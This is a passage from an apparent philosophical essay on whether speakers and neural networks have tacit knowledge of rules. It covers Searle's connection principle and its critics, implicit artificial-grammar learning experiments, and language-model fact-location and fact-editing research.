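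The other possibility is that neurons don't even cause aspectual shape. If no neurons cause it, then those active when we are awake don't, and conscious thoughts have no aspectual shape either. Searle can't accept this, because he holds that the state of the brain always suffices to cause the state of the mind. If only the neurons behind unconscious states fail to cause it, he has assumed what he set out to prove. A linguist who believes in deep unconscious rules will say that the neurons behind those rules do cause aspectual shape.

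Searle asks what fact gives an unconscious belief its shape, and Ludwig asks the same of a conscious one. The only fact that logically guarantees a conscious belief's shape is that it has that shape, and the cause is something about the brain. Ludwig's objection seems decisive against Searle's argument as it stands, because both answers are also available for unconscious states unless someone can explain why they are not.

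Ned Block raised a related question about what Searle means by "conscious". In one sense, a state is conscious if its owner can report it and reason with it. In that sense, Searle's principle looks arbitrary, because two states could be exactly alike in themselves while only one was connected to the mechanisms of speech and reasoning. It would be strange if only the connected state were about anything.

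In the other sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Searle confirmed that he meant this sense, and said he had no use for the other. Block asked how he could then be sure that deep unconscious states are unconscious. In one experiment, people heard a different recording in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other recording except things like whether the voice was male or female, but its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the one they were following. Perhaps there is something it is like to understand the second recording, although the part of the mind that talks has no access to it.

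This suggestion is hard to test, and Searle doesn't need to refute it. He would say that such listeners are dimly conscious of the second voice, as a driver on a familiar road is dimly conscious of the traffic. But if people can be dimly conscious of things they can't report, then speakers' inability to report their rules doesn't show that the rules are unconscious in Searle's sense.

### What does "in principle" allow?

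Searle imagines people who have exactly the brain state that in us is the desire for water. They look for water when they need it, but they can never become conscious of wanting it. This is how their brains are built, not an illness. Searle denies that they have a deep unconscious desire, though they seem to. He says the state is capable of causing a conscious desire, but something in these people blocks it.

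Block turned this answer against Searle. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave out the hard "g" when the word comes from a verb ending in "ng". If you tell them that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g", so they haven't just memorised a list of words. Block then imagined people who speak as we do and have the same brain state behind this pronunciation, but are conscious of applying the rule. By Searle's reasoning, we have a blockage that they lack, and our rule is accessible in principle after all. The same argument would apply to any rule of grammar.

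Searle might answer that Block's more conscious people don't exist. But his thirsty people don't exist either, and it is hard to see why their desire for water should depend on whether there are other people, like us, who are conscious of theirs.

Clark (1990), in *Aspects and algorithms*, illustrates the same difficulty by supposing that people are conscious because an extra part of the brain monitors the other parts, and that surgeons could give such a monitor to a hamster. If the hamster already had unconscious thoughts before the surgery, there may be no limit to what is accessible to consciousness in principle, and perhaps with enough added hardware even a cactus could become aware of growing towards the light. If it didn't, Searle has to explain why a person born without a working monitor has unconscious thoughts and the hamster doesn't.

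Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask for a version of the principle that is plausible and also conflicts with something cognitive scientists believe. To conflict with linguistics, the principle has to say that the very state in a speaker's head that represents the rules of grammar could itself have been conscious, given the laws of nature. The weaker claim that we can imagine being conscious of our grammar is one Chomsky never denied, and the invention of a pill that let people observe their own rules would not refute his theory. Linguists can also accept that somebody could have a conscious thought with the same content, since they think consciously about rules of grammar in their work.

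Fodor and Lepore doubt that every unconscious state could have been conscious. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. A common explanation is that the stored word is active but has not reached the level needed for consciousness. Once it reaches that level, it has quite different effects, such as enabling you to say the word. If a mental state's effects help determine which state it is, then the unconscious state may be one that could not have been conscious. The conscious one would be a different state with the same content, just as some shouts could not have been whispers. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical.

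Searle answered them in 1994 that "talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system" (quoted in González-Castán, 1999, *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*). On this view, an unconscious state only has to be able to cause a conscious state, not become one, so we don't have to decide whether the two are the same state.

González-Castán thinks that this leaves Searle unable to distinguish mental states from merely neural ones. If an unconscious belief is only neurons that could cause a conscious thought, there seems to be no reason to call it mental while the thought isn't occurring. A seed can cause a tree without being a kind of tree. González-Castán suspects that "unconscious" works like "false" in "false diamond", which doesn't pick out a kind of diamond. Searle could accept this without much difficulty, because he already regards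 much of the old dispute over whether unconscious mental states exist as a matter of terminology. But then the only difference between a belief about Denver and a rule of grammar is that the belief can produce a certain conscious thought and the rule can't, which linguists never denied.

Defining a state's content by the thoughts it can cause raises a further problem. Whatever lies behind the speaker's verdict on Anna's sentence causes a conscious thought that the sentence sounds wrong. Searle will say that this doesn't count, because the thought must have the same aspectual shape as the unconscious state. But the state behind the sleeping man's belief could cause many thoughts when he wakes, including that he is good at geography. We seem to need to know the state's content already in order to pick out the thought that gives it that content.

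### Could causes give a state its aspect?

Searle's opponents can also go beyond finding faults in his argument and try to say what gives an unconscious state its content. Gillett, in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, takes his answer from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defines content in terms of function. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain might represent food because states of that kind helped earlier frogs catch food. The definition doesn't refer to consciousness. Searle had said that an organ's function depends on our interests, but Clark points out that the heart would have been selected for pumping whether or not anyone cared.

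Evolutionary history doesn't fix what a state represents very precisely, however. The flies that fed earlier frogs were also small, dark and moving, and philosophers disagree about whether the frog's state represents food, flies or small dark things that move. The problem is worse with water, because every drink of water that helped our ancestors survive was also a drink of H2O, so facts about survival can't settle whether a state represents water or H2O. Searle is right that such facts leave aspectual shape open.

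The internal structure of a state can better distinguish a desire for water from a desire for H2O. If people think in a kind of inner language, as Jerry Fodor supposes, someone's thought of H2O would contain a symbol for hydrogen that also occurs in her thoughts about hydrogen balloons and acids, while her thought of water would not. If she lost that symbol, she could no longer want H2O as such, but she could still want water. Davies used this kind of difference to tell the rule reader from the memoriser, and it doesn't depend on whether she is conscious of either thought.

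Searle could say that these are still facts about mechanisms, seen from outside, and can't add up to a point of view. But he would again be relying on the claim that Kirk Ludwig challenged.

One of Searle's examples suggests that structure may be enough for rules. In a British car, driving on the left also keeps the steering wheel nearest the centre of the road. Searle says that he follows the rule about the left and not the one about the wheel, though both predict what he does. In a French car, which has its wheel on the left, the two rules would put him on opposite sides of the road. If he stays on the left, we have learned which rule guides him without asking him.

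Clark thinks the sciences of the mind need only this less demanding sort of precision, which he calls algorithmic fixity. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and different procedures for the same task have different observable effects. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition should take longer over 7 × 9 than over 2 × 9, while someone who has memorised the table may answer both equally fast. Brain damage would also affect the two procedures differently. Psychologists can use such evidence to work out which procedure a person uses, even if she could never become conscious of it.

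The same holds for syntax. B. Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein answered Searle with sentences containing "each other". English allows "The men like each other" and "The men expect each other to win", but not "The men expect Mary to kiss each other". The last one fails because "Mary" is the subject of "kiss". "Mary" also comes between "the men" and "each other" in "The men in the photograph on Mary's desk like each other", but that sentence is fine because "Mary" isn't the subject of anything in it. So the speaker's language system must treat the same word as a subject in one place and not in the other. That is at least very close to representing it under an aspect, though nobody is conscious of doing so.

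It does not follow that the system represents the rule as well as the subjects. Dan Lloyd, replying to Gillett, describes a view that would suit Searle better. A person would have authority over what she is thinking but would depend on science to learn how she came to think it. Her verdict on a sentence would have content, and whatever produced it would be a mechanism. This view is coherent for grammar, but it might be true of some rules and false of others, and we would have to find out which.

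If the connection principle were true, a network that could never be conscious would have no tacit knowledge, however neatly its parts divided up the work, because nothing in it would be about sentences. Teaching it to talk wouldn't change this. Searle argues that if a creature behaved as we do but was never conscious, and said it wanted water and not H2O, there would be no fact about what it meant by either word. He relies on Quine's argument that someone's behaviour leaves open whether he is talking about rabbits or about stages in the lives of rabbits. If a machine could be conscious, the principle would imply that only those of its states that could cause conscious thoughts had content.

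### Can there be a rule that nobody cites?

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker made a different objection in *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984). They followed Wittgenstein in treating a rule as a standard that people use. A chess teacher tells a pupil that bishops move diagonally, corrects him when he forgets, and points to the rule if he argues. People can't use a rule in any of these ways if nobody has ever stated it. On their view, a linguist can discover patterns in what people say and invent rules that fit them, but cannot discover that people have been following a rule they had never heard of.

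Their distinction between a rule and a pattern is real. Suppose the members of one chess club nearly always move the same knight first. A member who opens with a pawn has broken the pattern, but he hasn't made an illegal move, and nobody would correct him. Finding a cause of this habit in the members' brains wouldn't make it a rule of chess.

Grammar doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a foreigner asks, "Is the man who tall is happy?", English speakers will treat it as a mistake and may supply the right question, though they can't cite a rule. Similarly, if someone stands too close to a stranger at a party, the stranger will step back or frown, though neither of them could say what the proper distance is. So people can have a practice of correcting one another without anyone stating the standard. Baker and Hacker could reply that people are then using the particular sentence or distance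 as a standard, not the general rule.

Even if Baker and Hacker are right, Chomsky can still say that speakers have principles or procedures in their heads, as long as he stops calling them rules. Such a procedure would explain why a speaker rejects a sentence, but it would not justify her in rejecting it. Baker and Hacker's point does count against anyone who says that the hidden procedure also determines what is correct English. A mechanism can only show what a speaker will accept, and she might accept sentences that everyone around her rejects.

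This would make a machine's weights the wrong place to look for rules. The network that sorts sentences and outputs a single number doesn't correct anyone or cite any rules, so it would have no rules, even if engineers found a component that worked exactly like one. A language model that marks essays does cite rules of grammar and uses them to correct people's sentences. That might make it a participant in the practice, or only a source of sentences that participants can use, depending on what else taking part requires.

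### Does the speaker know the rule, or does a part of her?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett object to saying that the brain believes, decides or calculates. They argue that only a whole person does these things, just as an aeroplane flies and its engines don't. They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. We know what it means for a woman to believe that it will rain because she does things like take an umbrella and tell her friends to do the same, and her visual cortex can't do these things.

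Chomsky did not commit this fallacy in his original claim, since he said that the speaker knows the grammar. Someone who says that the speaker's language faculty knows the grammar does seem to commit it. But cognitive scientists usually need only the weaker claim that a part of the speaker carries information, and it is not generally a mistake to say this of a part. A car's fuel gauge, for example, carries information about how much petrol is left.

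In 1969, Daniel Dennett distinguished the personal level, where we explain what people do by what they want and believe, from the subpersonal level, where we explain how their parts make this possible. Stich's subdoxastic states belong to the subpersonal level. Dennett later replied to Bennett and Hacker that nobody should credit parts of the brain with beliefs in the full sense. He argued that scientists credit them with something simpler that resembles belief in some ways, because this helps explain how a person made of such parts can have real beliefs.

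This is a fair defence of the scientists' way of talking, provided that the simpler states do have content. But it doesn't show that a person knows a rule because some part of her represents it. A town's library may have a book about Sumerian grammar although nobody in the town knows Sumerian. Similarly, a state in a speaker's language faculty might carry the rule about relative clauses without the speaker knowing that rule. To show that she knows it, one would have to explain how the state's content becomes available to her, and she can't recognise the rule or reason with it, which are the most obvious ways it could.

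Bennett and Hacker's argument would apply directly to any engineer who said that a layer of a network, or a group of its weights, knew a rule. On their view, only the machine as a whole could know one, and only if it behaved sufficiently like a human being. A program that sorts sentences behaves very little like one. A language model behaves more like one, at least in conversation, but it doesn't eat, flinch or look for things it has lost, and for Bennett and Hacker such behaviour is a large part of what gives words like "know" and "believe" their meaning.

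## Do people learn rules without knowing that they know them?

Searle and his critics argued about whether someone could have a rule in mind that she could never become conscious of. Psychologists have studied the more modest question of whether people ever learn a rule without noticing. This is hard to study with real languages, because adults learned theirs long ago and nobody kept a record of what they heard. In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing tiny languages. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, describes this method as a laboratory analogue of language learning. Arthur Reber called learning rules without noticing "implicit learning".

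### A language of five letters

The sentences of such a language are strings of letters that mean nothing. A finite-state grammar determines which strings belong to it. The grammar works like a board game with a few squares, called states. You begin on one square, and each move adds a letter to the string. The moves open to you depend only on the square you are on. Here is a cut-down version of a grammar that appears in several of the experiments below:

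| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| A (start) | add M and go to B, or add V and go to C |
| B | add T and stay at B, or add V and go to D |
| C | add X and go to B |
| D | stop, or add R and go to C |

To make MTTV, you add M and move to B, add T twice while staying there, then add V and move to D, where you can stop. The string VXVRXV takes you through C, B, D, C, B and D. The grammar excludes VRXV because an opening V takes you to C, where the only letter you can add is X.

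Every pair of neighbouring letters in VRXV is legal somewhere, since VR, RX and XV all occur in VXVRXV. The string is wrong only because VR can't come at the beginning. Someone who had learned which letters can follow which, but nothing about the states, would accept it.

### What people could do and what they could say

In Reber's first experiment, published in 1967, people memorised strings from a grammar of this kind and then judged whether new strings fitted the rules. They classified 79 per cent of 44 new strings correctly but could not report the rules, according to *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994). Later experiments gave similar results. *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia* gives the usual accuracy as about 60 to 80 per cent.

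Reber concluded that people had unconsciously worked out the abstract structure of the grammar. His participants were like Chomsky's speakers, except that he knew exactly what they had read and which rules had produced it.

People could explain some of their judgements, however. In 1978 Reber and Rhianon Allen asked participants to justify their judgements as they made them, and they gave reasons for 821 out of 2,000. Most often they mentioned a pair of letters that was or wasn't allowed, and the first pair in the string accounted for 30 per cent of the reasons. These reasons weren't what Reber had in mind when he asked about rules.

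### Learning only the pairs

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested whether such pairs might be nearly all that people learn. Some students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Others spent the same time studying a list of 51 separate pairs, such as VX and TT, with about the same relative frequencies as in the strings. These students never saw a whole string, so they had no chance to work out the grammar. Everyone then judged the same test strings.

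The students who had studied whole strings did slightly better overall, but some test strings began with a letter that no grammatical string begins with, and students could not learn from a list of pairs which letters can come first. When Perruchet and Pacteau left those strings out, the students who had studied strings were right 59.3 per cent of the time and those who had studied pairs 61.0 per cent, which is no real difference.

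This shows that knowing the pairs is enough to perform at the usual level. It doesn't show that people who study whole strings rely on pairs, especially as the experimenters had told the group that studied pairs that the bad strings would contain new combinations of letters. In a second experiment, designed to address this, everyone studied strings, and the test included two kinds of bad string. One kind contained a pair that never occurs in the language. The other kind, such as VRXV, had only legal pairs, but one of them was in the wrong place.

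Perruchet and Pacteau scored their students by subtracting the percentage of good strings they rejected from the percentage of bad strings they rejected, so guessing would score about zero. The average was 19.6 for strings with an illegal pair and only 7.0 for strings with a legal pair in the wrong place. If the students had known the grammar, they should have noticed both kinds of mistake.

Still, students who had studied randomly ordered letters scored around zero, so those who scored seven had learned a little about where pairs belong. Most of what they learned seems to have been about the first pair in a string, though Perruchet and Pacteau warned that they had not designed the test to establish this.

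A list of legal pairs is also a set of rules, such as "T can follow M". Donelson Dulany and his co-workers had used the term "microrules" for small, imperfect rules like this. A student might use a single piece of knowledge about MT to judge every string that contains that pair, like the reader with one component for each letter. If so, she could have tacit knowledge of that microrule without tacit knowledge of the grammar. The experiment counts only against the claim that students have tacit knowledge of the grammar.

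### Is there anything besides fragments?

Lee Brooks argued that people might also remember whole strings and accept new ones that resemble them. He and John Vokey found that people were more likely to accept a new string if it resembled a studied one, and also more likely if it was grammatical. But strings that resemble studied ones also share more fragments with them, and Perruchet later argued that fragments could explain both effects.

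Reber had two replies to the view that people learn only fragments. The first was an experiment in which people studied some of a grammar's strings and then unscrambled the letters of the others. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the language as a whole, but only 0.04 with those in the strings they had studied. They seemed to have learned the grammar underlying the examples.

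The choice of puzzles turned out to be a simpler explanation for the pattern. The scrambled strings were the ones missing from the study list, so they contained many of the letters and letter pairs that were rare on that list. Anyone who solved the puzzles had to produce those pairs. Shanks and St. John report that Perruchet and his co-workers found the same pattern in people trained only on letter pairs.

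Reber's other argument, that people can apply what they learned to new symbols, is better. In 1969 he trained people on strings, then changed the letters but kept the grammar. They made no more errors in recalling the new strings than before. Gerry Altmann and others later had people study letter strings and then judge sequences of tones. If M, T and V become a low, a high and a middle note, MTTV becomes low, high, high, middle. Knowing that T can follow M doesn't help with the tones, but people who had studied the letters still did about five percentage points better than people who hadn't.

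People must have carried over something general, but not necessarily the whole grammar. In the small grammar above, for example, the first two letters are never the same. Shanks and St. John suggested that people notice a few regularities like this and might well report them if asked. Performance also usually suffered when the symbols changed. In one study, people who had practised with a single set of letters made twice as many errors when they switched to a new set. If they had been relying entirely on an abstract grammar, the switch should have made no difference.

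The difficulty comes partly from the grammars. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* points out that legal fragments capture most of the structure of a finite-state grammar, so it is hard to tell whether someone has learned the grammar or the fragments. English has another kind of dependency. "Either" requires "or" however many words come between them, and a phrase can contain another phrase of the same type, which can contain a third.

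*Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* reports an experiment with grammars that allow nesting. Participants could tell grammatical items from ungrammatical ones even when the ungrammatical items broke only a long-distance dependency, so that checking pairs and triples of neighbouring elements would not reveal the error. They also tended to choose the grammatical item when they were trying to choose the ungrammatical one, and when they thought they were guessing. This is the best evidence here that people can unconsciously learn more than fragments. But people might become sensitive to a long-distance dependency in several ways, only some of which would involve the experimenters' grammar.

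### What should an experimenter ask?

If people mostly learn pairs, they don't know the states of Reber's grammar, consciously or unconsciously, so they can't describe them. Shanks and St. John generalized this point as the information criterion, which requires an experimenter to show that the awareness test covers the information people actually used before concluding that they are unaware of what they have learned.

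Pawel Lewicki's experiments show how easily a test of awareness can miss what people have learned. People watched for a digit that appeared in one quarter of a screen and pressed a button to show where it was. On every seventh trial, its position followed from its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. Over thousands of trials people became faster, and they slowed down when Lewicki changed the rules. None of them could report a rule, or even say which four trials mattered. But the sixth trial alone helped predict the seventh. For example, if the digit was in the first quarter on the sixth trial, two of the four positions were twice as likely as the other two on the seventh. People could have become faster by noticing this, and Lewicki would still have classed them as unaware, because he only counted reports of complete sequences as awareness.

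The other requirement, the sensitivity criterion, is that a test of awareness must pick up all the conscious knowledge that bears on the task, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. Asking people what they learned is a poor way to meet this requirement, because most people recognise far more than they can recall. Shanks and St. John recommended making the two tests as alike as possible, with only the instructions different.

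Perruchet and Pacteau had already tried something close to this. In a third experiment, they showed people all 25 possible pairs of the five letters and asked how sure they were of having seen each one. On a scale from 1 (sure they had not) to 6 (sure they had), pairs from the studied strings averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated what each person would have scored on the test from the first experiment by rejecting any string that contained a pair they didn't recognise. The average was 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the people who had actually taken that test after studying strings.

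Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reached a similar result with a different method. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers were accurate enough to account for how well the same people classified whole strings, and they showed more knowledge than people volunteered when asked an open question.

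Reber's side could answer that people may pass these tests on a hunch. Someone can pick out the letter pair RX because it looks familiar, without remembering seeing it or knowing why it stands out. Perruchet and Pacteau admitted that recognition may partly depend on how easily one takes in a pair of letters, and that this isn't conscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John replied that if researchers go back from recognition tests to verbal reports, they will never be able to meet the sensitivity criterion, and so will never be able to demonstrate unconscious learning.

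That is a real problem for Reber, but it doesn't make the objection false. A person who merely feels that RX looks right is in much the same position as the speaker who feels that the sentence about Anna sounds wrong.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Zoltán Dienes asked whether people knew that they knew anything, instead of testing what they could recognise. In *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, Dienes and Scott explain two ways to find out, both of which require people to say how confident they are after each judgement.

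The guessing criterion uses only the answers that people call pure guesses. If more of those are right than expected by chance, people have knowledge that they don't know they have. The zero-correlation criterion uses all the answers. People who can tell when they know the answer should be more confident when they are right. If their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong, they apparently can't tell when they know the answer.

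One experiment, quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, met both criteria. People were right 65 per cent of the time when they said they were guessing, and there was no detectable link between confidence and accuracy. But only ten people contributed to the 65 per cent figure, and a weak link could easily go undetected in such a small group.

Dienes and Scott obtained a more mixed result with 80 people. When participants put their confidence at 50 per cent, meaning that they were guessing, they were right 57 per cent of the time. By the guessing criterion, this indicated some unconscious knowledge. But average confidence was 69 per cent for correct answers and 66 per cent for wrong ones, a small but reliable difference, so participants had some idea of when they knew.

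Both criteria concern a person's knowledge that a particular string is grammatical, which Dienes and Scott call judgment knowledge. They contrast it with structural knowledge, the knowledge of letters, fragments or rules behind that judgment. The distinction fits grammar very well. An English speaker is certain of her verdict on Anna's sentence, so her judgment knowledge is conscious and would fail the guessing criterion, even though her structural knowledge is unconscious.

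To measure structural knowledge, Dienes and Scott asked people whether each answer came from a guess, an intuition, a rule they could state, a memory, or knowledge they had before the experiment, though hardly anyone chose the last option. An intuition meant that they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right. In the first experiment, with 25 people, 81 per cent of the answers were guesses or intuitions. People were right about 65 per cent of the time on those answers, and 76 per cent of the time when they cited a rule or a memory.

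People may not classify their own answers precisely. Those who chose "guess" in the second experiment gave an average confidence of 56 per cent, although the instructions defined a guess as having no basis at all. Still, a second task during study affected some categories of answer and not others. Half the people in that experiment had to call out random numbers in time with a metronome while they studied, which made them less likely to cite rules later. Among people who had been told to search for rules, it also lowered the accuracy of answers they attributed to rules or memory, from over 70 per cent to about 60. The accuracy of guesses and intuitions stayed at around 60 per cent throughout.

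If people had labelled their answers at random, the distraction should have affected all the answers equally. The results suggest that "I could state a rule" and "it just seems right" describe two different ways of reaching an answer. However, several of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and similar earlier findings have not held up well. In 1988 Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent reported that a distracting task harmed conscious learning and spared unconscious learning, but Robin Green and David Shanks could not reproduce the result. And when Dienes, Broadbent and Berry had people generate random digits while studying strings, the task reduced learning by about the same amount in those searching for rules and those only looking at the strings.

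### Picking out the unaware afterwards

In most experiments on unconscious learning, the group as a whole is somewhat aware. Researchers have often dealt with this by selecting the people who scored zero on the awareness test and checking whether they too had learned. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that this method can produce evidence of unconscious learning where there is none.

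Every test score depends partly on luck. A student who knows a fair amount about the letter pairs may be unlucky on the awareness test and score zero. Her luck is unlikely to be as bad on the other test, so she will probably do better there and look like an unconscious learner. A researcher who selects everyone with a score of zero will include students like her.

Shanks simulated awareness and performance scores for 200 people. The two scores had a correlation of 0.28, and the average performance was 101, where zero would mean no learning. He then selected the people whose awareness score was zero or less. Their average performance was still 64. How far performance drops depends on the correlation. If the correlation is *r*, people who are *z* standard deviations below average in awareness will on average be only *r* × *z* standard deviations below average in performance. With *r* at 0.28,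 people one standard deviation below average in awareness should on average be only 0.28 standard deviations below average in performance.

Finding a whole group that shows no awareness doesn't solve this problem either, unless the test of awareness is a good one. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments in which people searched for a target among other shapes and got faster when an arrangement repeated. None of the experiments had found significant awareness of the repetitions. When Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks combined the results, they found a small but clear degree of awareness. Each experiment alone had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

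Most of the 32 researchers who recently published recommendations for studying unconscious processes accepted selection after the fact. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that researchers should abandon it. They are concerned mainly with images that people barely see, and with selecting trials rather than people. They argue that when someone reports seeing nothing on a trial, her evidence may only have fallen near the line between two answers, and her eyes may still have been giving her usable information under those conditions.

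The guessing criterion looks vulnerable to the same objection, since it also selects the trials on which people report nothing. Suppose each string feels more or less familiar to a person, and she says "guess" whenever the feeling is close to her dividing line between grammatical and ungrammatical. The strings just above the line will still be grammatical slightly more often than those just below it, so she will be right somewhat more than half the time. She is conscious of the feeling but thinks it too faint to mention. Ian Phillips said the same of blindsight patients, and a figure of 57 per cent is compatible with this explanation.

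The objection is weaker against the claim about structural knowledge. A person who notices a faint familiarity may still have no idea what makes one string more familiar than another. Schmidt and colleagues also recommend looking for conditions that change one measure but not the other or, better, that move the two in opposite directions. Dienes and Scott's metronome experiment is of the first type, but it would be more convincing if another condition had improved people's intuitions while making their stated rules worse.

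The experiments are fairly good evidence that people often can't say why a string seems right. The evidence that they have knowledge without any inkling of having it is much weaker. Even the learning is sometimes hard to detect. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* describes three experiments that used reaction times to test for learning, without asking for any judgements, and found none. The measure may have been at fault. A working measure of this kind would have been useful because people can take the test without being prompted to think about rules.

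### From letters back to English

Perruchet and Pacteau's students learned pairs in ten minutes, so their results don't show that English speakers, who have had years to learn, also know only fragments. But the fragment explanation does apply to some of the linguists' examples. Chomsky's ungrammatical question "Is the man who tall is happy?" contains the words "who tall", which hardly ever occur together. A person could reject the question for that reason alone, without knowing that "the man who is tall" is the subject.

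Knowledge of fragments doesn't explain why English speakers reject "What did Anna meet the man who wrote?" Every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence is ordinary English, and so are much longer stretches. For example, "Did Anna meet the man who wrote?" is a good question at a party where one man wrote and the others painted. The problem is the relation between "what" and the gap after "wrote", where the object would normally go. To detect that problem, a speaker who knew only fragments would have to have stored the whole sentence, which almost nobody has heard before.

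## Can a neural network have tacit knowledge of a rule?

Psychologists have to infer what people have stored from their answers. With a neural network, researchers can read every weight, change any of them and run the same input again. They can therefore alter one internal component and see which answers change, which nobody can do with Davies's rule reader and memoriser.

Neural networks first entered this debate as an argument against hidden rules. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, argued against what it called the explicit inaccessible rule view. On that view, the rules of a language are stored in the mind as sentences, and speakers can't state them only because the rules are accessible just to a specialised language system or are written in a code that only this system uses. Rumelhart and McClelland thought a mechanism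 could produce rule-like behaviour without storing any rules. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, with no rule stored in the wax.

Their test case was the English past tense. Young children get a few common verbs right, such as "came" and "went", but later begin to say "comed" or "camed". At that stage, if an experimenter persuades them that "rick" is the word for some action, they will say that someone "ricked". The psychologist Jean Berko had taken such answers to invented words as evidence that children unconsciously know a rule.

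Rumelhart and McClelland's network had input units for the sounds of a verb like "walk", output units for the sounds of "walked", and an adjustable connection from every input unit to every output unit. If an output unit was wrongly off, training slightly strengthened its connections from the active input units, and if it was wrongly on, training slightly weakened them. The trained network formed many past tenses correctly, both regular and irregular, and made some of the same mistakes as children. Critics replied that the network made these mistakes largely because the training list had suddenly grown from 10 verbs to 420. Twenty-five years later, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate.

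Even if Rumelhart and McClelland were right about the past tense, their argument counts only against stored rules. Davies's definition of tacit knowledge also covers rules built into the processing, as in the shop till whose circuit always adds a fifth to the price. Unlike the honeycomb, which has no tacit knowledge because nothing in it represents anything, the network has units that stand for sounds. Tacit knowledge of the rule also requires that one component supply the ending for every regular verb. The network seems to meet this condition partly, which places it somewhere between the rule reader and the memoriser. "Walk" and "talk" share most of their sounds, so they use many of the same connections, whereas "walk" and "need" have few connections in common.

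### Three conditions for a network

Davies concluded in 1990 that most neural networks could not have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge and argues that language models can meet them. She illustrates this with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

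- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something. Here they are words about landmarks and cities.
- Causal systematicity: wherever several inputs and outputs share a pattern, one component must be responsible for all of them. A single causal common factor would have to lead from every sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris".
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that share the pattern must also share some physical property that sets this component to work. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here. For the rule reader, the property was the letter b at the start of a string.

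Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. In such a network, a word is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same component will handle both, so the network can't be causally systematic either.

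Budding replies that the condition is too strict. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that related inputs only need to have similar vectors, because the network will then tend to process them in the same way.

Closeness can't be the whole answer, because the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are also close together, and the model has to give different answers about the two cities. The answer also depends on which differences the later layers ignore. For example, a component that reads only the first number of a vector gets 3 from both (3, 1) and (3, −2). If the two patterns for "coffee" are alike in this way, they share a property that activates the same component, even though no single unit displays it. That would meet Davies's original condition.

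Language models have a further advantage over the networks of 1990. A GPT-type model starts with the same vector for a word wherever it occurs, adds a vector for the word's position, and brings in the context only in later layers. The input for "coffee" therefore always contains the same component. Budding's weaker condition is mainly needed for the later layers, and for sentences that express one fact in different words.

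### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's evidence that a model can be causally systematic comes from an early study of how models store facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. They first tried to find where in the network a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, has its effect.

Researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt about the Space Needle and recorded all its internal activity. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name "Space Needle", so that the model usually failed to give the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If the right answer came back, that state mattered for producing it. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an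 average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last word of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. They treated part of a middle layer as a memory in which a key vector *k*, standing for the subject, retrieves a value vector *v*, standing for what the model associates with it. A matrix of weights *W* does the retrieving, so that *Wk* = *v*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, in Budding's version of the example, one finds a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome" and then changes *W* so that the tower's key *k*\* retrieves it. In the simplest case the new matrix is

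*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*).

Multiplying this by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. A key at right angles to *k*\* retrieves the same value as before, so the edit does not affect unrelated subjects. The actual method also accounts for some keys being much more common than others.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on all the original prompts and on 96.4 per cent of the paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

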